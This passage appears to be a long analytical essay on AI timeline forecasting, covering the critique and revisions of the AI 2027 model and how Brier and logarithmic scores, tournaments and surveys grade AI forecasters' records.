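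Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in December 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They admitted that their original reasoning was underdeveloped but now thought the accelerating curve deserved more than 45% weight. METR's researchers had argued that an AI that can do at least 80% of the tasks people can do, at every length, has an infinite 80% horizon by definition. If such an AI arrives on a definite date, the horizon must grow from minutes to infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth can't do.

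titotal had found infinite horizons absurd, since a person with unlimited time could accomplish almost anything. Lifland's answer is that the horizon compares AI with people. An infinite horizon means the AI keeps up with them at every length, and it could still fail at tasks no person can do. This is a good answer, but it only shows that growth must speed up at some point before such an AI exists. Horizons could grow exponentially until shortly before then, which Lifland accepts is conceivable.

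He therefore also argues that long projects all depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills improves at many long tasks at once. To test the curve against his intuition, he estimated how hard various doublings would be before working out what his estimates implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave *r* = 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. By his judgement, the published curve accelerated too much at short horizons and too little at long ones.

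Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* now provides some evidence for this mechanism. It argues that AI is already well into superexponential growth on large software tasks whose results are easy to check, because AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes. On many other tasks, poor judgement still holds it back. An AI laboratory's programming includes both kinds of task, so evidence from easily checked tasks probably exaggerates how close a superhuman coder is.

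### Fitting the past

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025. Its typical curves missed METR's measurements of older systems, the accelerating curve by the most. They also implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made progress on algorithms only 3–30% faster.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the speed-up calculation was wrong but argued that titotal wanted too close a fit to the past. He saw little point in designing the accelerating curve to match past data, because it described something that had not happened yet. He thought titotal was holding a forecast about human affairs to the standards of physics.

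titotal did better on the poor fit, which came from a bug in the code. Suppose AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 at the end. The code calculated the halfway factor as the geometric mean of the two, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1 this way, which gives √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87 and a halfway factor of 1.87. When extended into the past, the faulty version gave factors below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. Fixing the bug moved the model's median forecast about nine months later.

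After the fix, the accelerating curve matched the old measurements well, while the exponential curve fitted the earliest ones worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed the good match largely to luck, since they had not checked it before publication.

A close fit doesn't identify the right curve, however. METR had measured only 11 models, and titotal drew six curves that someone could defend as fitting the measurements, if allowed to explain away awkward points:

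| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, from the 2024–25 rate | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The accelerating curve with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady growth at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady growth at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
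| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique enough to say that it would have been at home on its own blog, and Zvi agreed that forecasters usually underrate this uncertainty. A forecaster who picks one of these curves has to rely on theory, so the weakness of the theory matters more than the quality of the fit.

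### Starting from fifteen nanoseconds

When one reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025. Zvi agreed that something was wrong and said that a good way to fix a model is to play with it until it gives a stupid answer.

In the formula, the 45-month limit depends only on *T* and *r*, not on the starting horizon. Lowering the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, but because the curve accelerates, it reaches Jurkovic's month-and-a-half horizon only 15 months later.

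Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If doublings get easier as AI improves, they must be much harder for an AI with a tiny horizon. With *r* = 0.9, going back 36 doublings makes the first one take about 16 years instead of 4.5 months, and the delay grows from 15 months to about 160 years, which answers the objection about nanoseconds.

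The forecast also depends heavily on *T* and *r*. Lifland and Jurkovic gave *T* a range but fixed *r* at 0.9 in every accelerating run. With *T* at 4.5 months, the horizon reaches ten years after 28 months if *r* is 0.85 and after 51 months if it is 0.95, and nobody had evidence precise enough to choose between these values. Lifland gave *r* a range in his May 2025 update. This and other changes moved his medians to 2029 and 2030 in the two models.

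### Corrections and labels

titotal found that the second model's code never used the curve its forecasters had fitted to RE-Bench scores. They had entered their own dates instead. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates and agreed to make this clearer.

The best-known graph had a similar problem, because it showed a curve that the model had not produced. Its caption described doublings getting 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Kokotajlo and Alexander had cited new METR results as consistent with this curve. AI Futures Project apologised and later found that a bug had also distorted the curve. It pointed out that the model's actual central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have supported the model more strongly. Even so, readers who compared the results with the graph were not testing the model.

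The AI Futures Project had offered rewards for criticism, and it paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems they had identified, and a few smaller ones that the project itself found, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that forecasts of AI doom need traditional peer review. Zvi answered that titotal's critique was the peer review. The project's openness did improve the model, but a commenter on Zvi's essay objected that academic reviewers check papers before publication, whereas most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read the uncorrected version.

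The title also misled people. A commenter on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quoted the website's first footnote, which says that the scenario shows "something like our mode" and that the medians are somewhat later. *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this made the title very odd, because if the forecasters' own medians were right, events would discredit the warning just before anyone needed it. One of the forecasters replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for each person who worked on the timeline model.

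When the AI Futures Project published later dates that winter, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported a larger delay than there had been. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The project corrected the newspapers in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

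### Does a flawed model beat intuition?

titotal objected most strongly to people making life decisions on the basis of the model. A physicist expects a model to have a sound theory behind it or to match existing data, and titotal thought this one did neither. titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid relying on some timeline. For example, a student who goes to law school pays now for a career that AGI might cut short. "Extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle whether the student should go, because it could mean spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years or taking AI lab leaders' short timelines seriously. Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that "vibes+modeling" is better than vibes alone.

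Some people who agreed with titotal about the curve still defended the use of such models. One of them, an admirer of titotal's work, wrote the response *The practical value of flawed models* and had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. Readers can change an assumption they reject in a published model, which they can't do with a forecaster's intuition.

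Zvi accepts that even the least bad model available must reach some minimum quality, but he thinks this one did. The model at least changed its makers' minds. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2035 to 2032 in late 2024, partly because early versions gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of the second model. They probably would not have changed their estimates if they had only been using the model to justify fixed opinions.

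But trusting a model over intuition can also make a forecast worse. Lifland had given 2030 as his overall median, later than either model's, because he suspected the models contained mistakes he had not found. There were mistakes, and in August 2026 he wrote that his own date looked more accurate than the second model's December 2028.

### The dates move back and then forward

At the end of 2025 the project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading laboratory would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The new model works out how much effective compute such an AI needs, and it includes the growth of computing power and human research staff as well as AI's contribution to research. These are the medians for an Automated Coder that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave next:

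| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | A new model, and slower progress than in the scenario |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster horizon growth and more capable coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more methods of estimation |

The April revision combined new measurements with new opinions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, after METR revised its measure and tested newer models. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change removes 1.6 doublings, which accounts for at most about six months of his year-and-a-half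 revision.

By August the forecasters shared some of titotal's doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". People disagreed strongly about the growth curve, and it was unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They added two methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other, their favourite, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

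A METR study measured uplift at 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. The same calculation gives spring 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for 4. The date is still uncertain, but it depends much less on an arbitrary curve.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and they feed into the same larger model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the forecasters may have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. They also decided to assume in all later forecasts that development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Some earlier forecasts did not clearly assume this, so older and newer dates are harder to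 compare.

### Grading their own scenario

Besides its dates, *AI 2027* made many smaller predictions that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure was moving relative to the scenario and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%.

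The grade depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the measures. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and taking the median prediction gave 84%. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as on the model's central path to a 2027 superhuman coder, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph. They later raised the overall figure to about 75% as more data came in. In August they raised it to between 70% and 90%, after dropping some older predictions.

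The blog Second Thoughts complained that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up in AI research, which drives the scenario, was only 17% of what the forecasters had predicted. One forecaster replied that AI labs' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that AI is useful, but it doesn't measure whether AI is speeding up its own development.

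That measure soon gave the opposite impression. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

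They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless laboratories deliberately slow down. A laboratory reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

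### Good updating or an unreliable method?

The November forecast came partly from simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. Lifland and colleagues also used the existing model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. The median was later when the futures also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

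This procedure assumes that the model was sound and that an unlikely future occurred. But when a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. The observation may also be inaccurate, since METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If the model is wrong, the futures that happen to match one measurement may be a poor guide to what comes next.

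Frequent revision doesn't in itself count against a forecaster. Someone who kept the same date throughout 2026 would have had to ignore a lot of evidence. But good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own revisions. If Kokotajlo had expected in January to move his date earlier by June, he should have moved it in January.

His record suggests that he changed his forecasts too little each time. In the history that AI Futures Project compiled, his median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, in four steps. It then moved later four times by January 2026, and his forecasts have moved earlier three times since. These eleven changes reversed direction only twice. If each change were equally likely to go either way, there would be five reversals on average, and two or fewer about 5% of the time. The evidence is weak because some of the early medians are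 reconstructed from other statements, and the one from 2020 concerned a "point of no return", not AGI.

Large swings in a forecast can also be a sign of overreacting to news. If a forecaster first gives an event a probability *p* and then updates correctly, the squares of all the later changes add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question is settled, which is never more than 0.25. Three swings between 30% and 60% add up to 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 with the question still open. One forecaster could exceed the average through bad luck, but a group whose members regularly did so would be overreacting. The AI Futures Project publishes full probability distributions with its revisions, so outsiders could run this test on a fixed event, such as the arrival of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028.

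The reasons for each revision are also informative. Some revisions reflect new evidence about AI, such as METR's test results for a new model, while others correct errors in the forecasters' code, such as a bug fix that moved the date by nine months. The 2025 revisions were mostly code corrections, and the 2026 revisions were mostly responses to new evidence, with some changes of opinion mixed in.

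If the November forecast proves right, the uncorrected model of April 2025 will have given better dates than the corrected one, but that would not be a reason to restore its bugs. A fairer test would keep every published version unchanged and compare its predictions for time horizons, uplift and revenue with those of a simple exponential trend. If the more complex versions don't predict measurements made after their publication better than the trend does, their makers could remove the added complexity without losing accuracy.

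## Scoring forecasters on what has already happened

People who distrust a forecaster's model can instead look at how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. This works even for forecasters who rely on intuition and can't explain their numbers. It requires a rule for scoring probabilities and enough settled questions to tell skill from luck.

### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero.

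Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that AI has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone, and states the probability *p*. The expected Brier score is

0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*² = 0.24 + (*p* − 0.6)²

If a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening and reports a probability *p*, their expected squared-error score (lower scores are better) is lowest when *p* is 0.6. If the rule used the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome instead of its square, the expected score would be 0.6 − 0.2*p*, and the forecaster would do best by claiming to be certain that the event will happen.

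Forecasters are calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that the events they give 30% happen about 30% of the time. If AI reaches 30% of the milestones on a list, someone who gives every milestone 30% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the ones AI will reach from the rest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists a second component of the Brier score, called resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Lower Brier scores are better, and the person who always says 30% averages 0.21 on that list. A forecaster who gives two thirds of the milestones 10% and the rest 70%, and is also calibrated, averages 0.13.

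### How much one answer shows

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 60% chance of happening by a certain date and forecaster B gives it 20%.

| Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the milestone | 0.16 | 0.64 | 3 to 1 for A |
| AI does not reach it | 0.36 | 0.04 | 2 to 1 for B |

The last column compares the probabilities that A and B gave to the actual outcome. If AI reaches the milestone, A gave that outcome three times the probability that B did. If it doesn't, B's 80% was twice A's 40%. The difference between their logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio, so adding up the scores over many questions is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

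Someone who began by thinking the two forecasters' probabilities equally likely to be right would move to 75% for A after a success, or 67% for B after a failure. Neither result is enough to dismiss the other forecaster. If such milestones happen 60% of the time, the evidence in A's favour would take an average of about eight independent questions to reach 20 to 1. If B had said 50% instead of 20%, it would take about 150.

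Questions about AI are seldom independent, because a new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and reading at once. Suppose forecaster A gives AI a 60% chance of passing each of ten benchmarks, forecaster B gives 20%, and AI passes them all. If the benchmarks are independent, the evidence favours A by 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If a single breakthrough was responsible for all ten passes, it favours A by only 3 to 1. For cases in between, statisticians estimate the effective number of questions as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two of the *n* outcomes. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones.

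### The first results of the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most elaborate attempt so far to score experts and superforecasters on the same questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run it, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the organisers had spent about six months writing definitions. Participants argued in teams and could win money for accurately forecasting nearer events, persuading others, and predicting what other participants would say.

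The organisers chose experts for their work on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological risks. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, as saying he noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning. But McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

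| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four results had the same cause, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1. (Either figure is rough, because each probability summarises a whole group.)

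Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored about equally. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

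In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have done better because they knew more about AI, but the same pattern would appear if specialists always expected fast progress in their own field.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change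 rule but not the trend rule.

The no-change rule did well on average, but its score can't have come from the AI benchmarks, which rose steeply. A method can do well over 38 assorted questions and still be useless for the four that someone interested in AGI would care about.

### A survey that was mostly right about 2025

Another group did much better on benchmarks, though over a shorter period. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025 and received answers from 421, whom it had recruited mostly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best results at the end of the year:

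| Benchmark | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right. They were also easier than the starting points suggest, because OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%, and some respondents knew this when they answered.

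The forecasters were less successful with events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated baseline of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even from the correct baseline they would have predicted at most $19.2 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

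The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are far too few to show that the group was bad at forecasting risk. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI stopped rating that danger.

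### Intervals that could not all be right

A group's median forecast can be accurate even when its members are very overconfident, because their overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each question, they had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

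Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, showed that readers' forecasts were overconfident without waiting for the answers. If the readers' 90% ranges were calibrated, about 90% would contain the answer over many questions. One question asked what share of human contestants the best AI would beat in a programming competition. The ranges were so narrow, and overlapped so little, that no possible result lies inside more than half of them. Carlini found similar overconfidence on every question.

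The readers could easily have avoided this by answering 0 to 100% when they had no idea. Carlini sees the same fault in people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who think language models are a fad.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

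Many of the forecasts came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Todd joined in August 2025 and was more optimistic about AI than most members. He expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

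On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the median expert surveyed expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but by his count the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025.

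Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most of the panel expected three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached that in April. He forecast six hours, which looked about right in October. He may have been too optimistic about revenue, with a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, a figure the two companies had passed by July.

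Nearly all forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers again, and the median answer for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the whole survey covered 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues.) OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

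The expert panel's forecast on the same subject is harder to judge. Tetlock and Karger report a median probability of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Brier score for this forecast is 0.16, which is good, but it would have been the same if the solution had come in 2039. With a single deadline, judges can't distinguish forecasters who expected the event soon from those who expected it just before the deadline. To do that, they need each forecaster to give probabilities for several dates, and they have to score each one.

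Todd's misses are also not fully independent, because several came from the same judgement. He writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, which made those forecasts too low, and presumably many other people's too. The underestimates are good evidence that most forecasters were wrong about the speed of AI progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they always will be. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected the mistake in late 2025.

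The FrontierMath forecasts also include exceptions to "almost everyone." The AI Digest respondents forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were off by less than a percentage point. Todd made his forecast months later, for a date a year further away, and it was much too low. One benchmark is not enough to show that a newsletter's readers are better forecasters than Todd, and he would probably not draw that conclusion.

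### One hit out of five

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. The site grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. On September 4, 2026, it listed 11, of which five had been settled, four of them as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.
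- Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one hit was Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which he made in a bet.

Both verdicts can be accurate because they concern different predictions. The ledger collects bold statements that attracted attention, mostly from people who expected a lot from AI. Todd looked mainly at the typical answers of large groups, which tend to be cautious. Someone could use his examples to make an equally honest ledger of five forecasts, for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons, revenue and the mathematics problem. The typical forecast was too low each time, so predictions of slow progress would score zero out of five. The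 Olympiad medal would fit in either ledger, as a hit for Yudkowsky or a miss for the superforecasters who gave it a 2.3% chance.

It also matters when someone chooses the predictions. The site's history shows that it added Hinton's prediction in June 2026, five years after the deadline, when it was clear that hospitals still employed radiologists. Tournaments and surveys avoid this problem because their organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. The ledger's six open predictions will be a fairer test for the same reason. One of them, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, puts human-level AI about a decade away. Predictions like his take longer to come true than predictions of imminent success take to fail, so a young ledger will contain few correct predictions from people who expect slow progress.

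The grader also decides what a prediction meant. AI Forecast Ledger quotes Hinton as saying that deep learning would "do better than radiologists". It counted this as true only if AI had displaced radiologists, and marked it wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. This is a fair test of Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but testing the claim about ability would have required comparing AI's diagnoses with those of radiologists.

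Counting hits also discards information that a proper scoring rule would use. It counts a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that is thirty years off, although Todd's comparison suggests that company leaders' errors were mostly near misses. It also treats each prediction as if its author had been certain. If the five forecasters had each privately given their prediction a 20% chance, one hit out of five would be perfect calibration, though they would still deserve criticism for sounding more confident than they were.

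### Why rare events defeat the scores

Even a long and fairly chosen record may not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare events. In a proof by Narayanan and Kapoor, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, so G says 1% even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events. To have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

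To see where these numbers come from, call G's minimum ε, so that ε = 0.01 in the example.

1. F and G differ only on events whose true probability *p* is below ε. By the same algebra as before, G's expected Brier score on such an event is worse by (ε − *p*)². Averaged over all events, the gap is ε³/3, or about one in three million. Under the logarithmic score it is about ε²/4, or one in 40,000.
2. Luck affects the scores much more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/*N*).
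3. F's advantage becomes visible only when this standard deviation is much smaller than the gap. *N* must therefore be large compared with 0.1 divided by the square of the gap. Squaring ε² gives ε⁴ and squaring ε³ gives ε⁶, so *N* grows in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹².

Much of the difficulty arises because F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on every event with a true probability above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. The number of questions needed would fall to roughly 10/ε², or about 100,000, under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those questions would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those events would happen.

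The error is even easier to detect if we look only at G's 1% forecasts. If G gives a 1% chance to events that practically never happen, 300 independent questions are enough to raise serious doubts, because if each event really had a 1% chance, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of them happened. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore exaggerate when they call this kind of error "simply empirically undetectable".

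Their conclusion about extinction still holds, though, because nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble human extinction. More forecasts wouldn't solve this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems that now forecast about as well as the best people, and such systems could answer a great many questions about rare events. We could then learn whether they exaggerate the chance of, say, floods and bank failures, but we would still have to guess whether they also exaggerate the chance of extinction.

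A forecast that gives AGI a middling probability is much easier to test than one that gives extinction a small probability. The tournament's experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%. Astral Codex Ten notes that survival to 2100 would hardly show who was right. It would favour the superforecasters by 0.996 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1, and it would take about 113 independent cases of survival to reach 20 to 1. If two people give AGI by 2035 chances of 60% and 20%, its arrival by then would favour the first by 3 to 1, and its failure to arrive would favour the second by 2 to 1.

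The scores also don't reflect which errors matter. Mistaking a one-in-a-million risk for a 1% risk worsens a forecaster's logarithmic score by about 0.01 per question on average, compared with about 0.02 for mistaking a 60% chance for 50%. Yet a government might reorganise its whole AI policy because of the first mistake and would hardly notice the second.

Underestimating the probability of a rare event can worsen a forecaster's score far more than overestimating it. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, which no later success can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster will therefore choose the higher end of a range. Someone who thinks that 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be correct should indeed report the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower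 one.

The same problem affects forecasts of AGI with very short deadlines. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. Forecasts between 20% and 80% are better supported, partly because, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris, most research on how to forecast well comes from questions in that range.

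### From benchmarks to AGI

If forecasters have been right about benchmarks, we have some reason to trust their next benchmark forecast. Their record may also support their AGI dates, depending on what people with other dates predicted. If one person expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2070, and both correctly predicted this year's benchmark scores, we can't use those scores to judge which of them is right about AGI.

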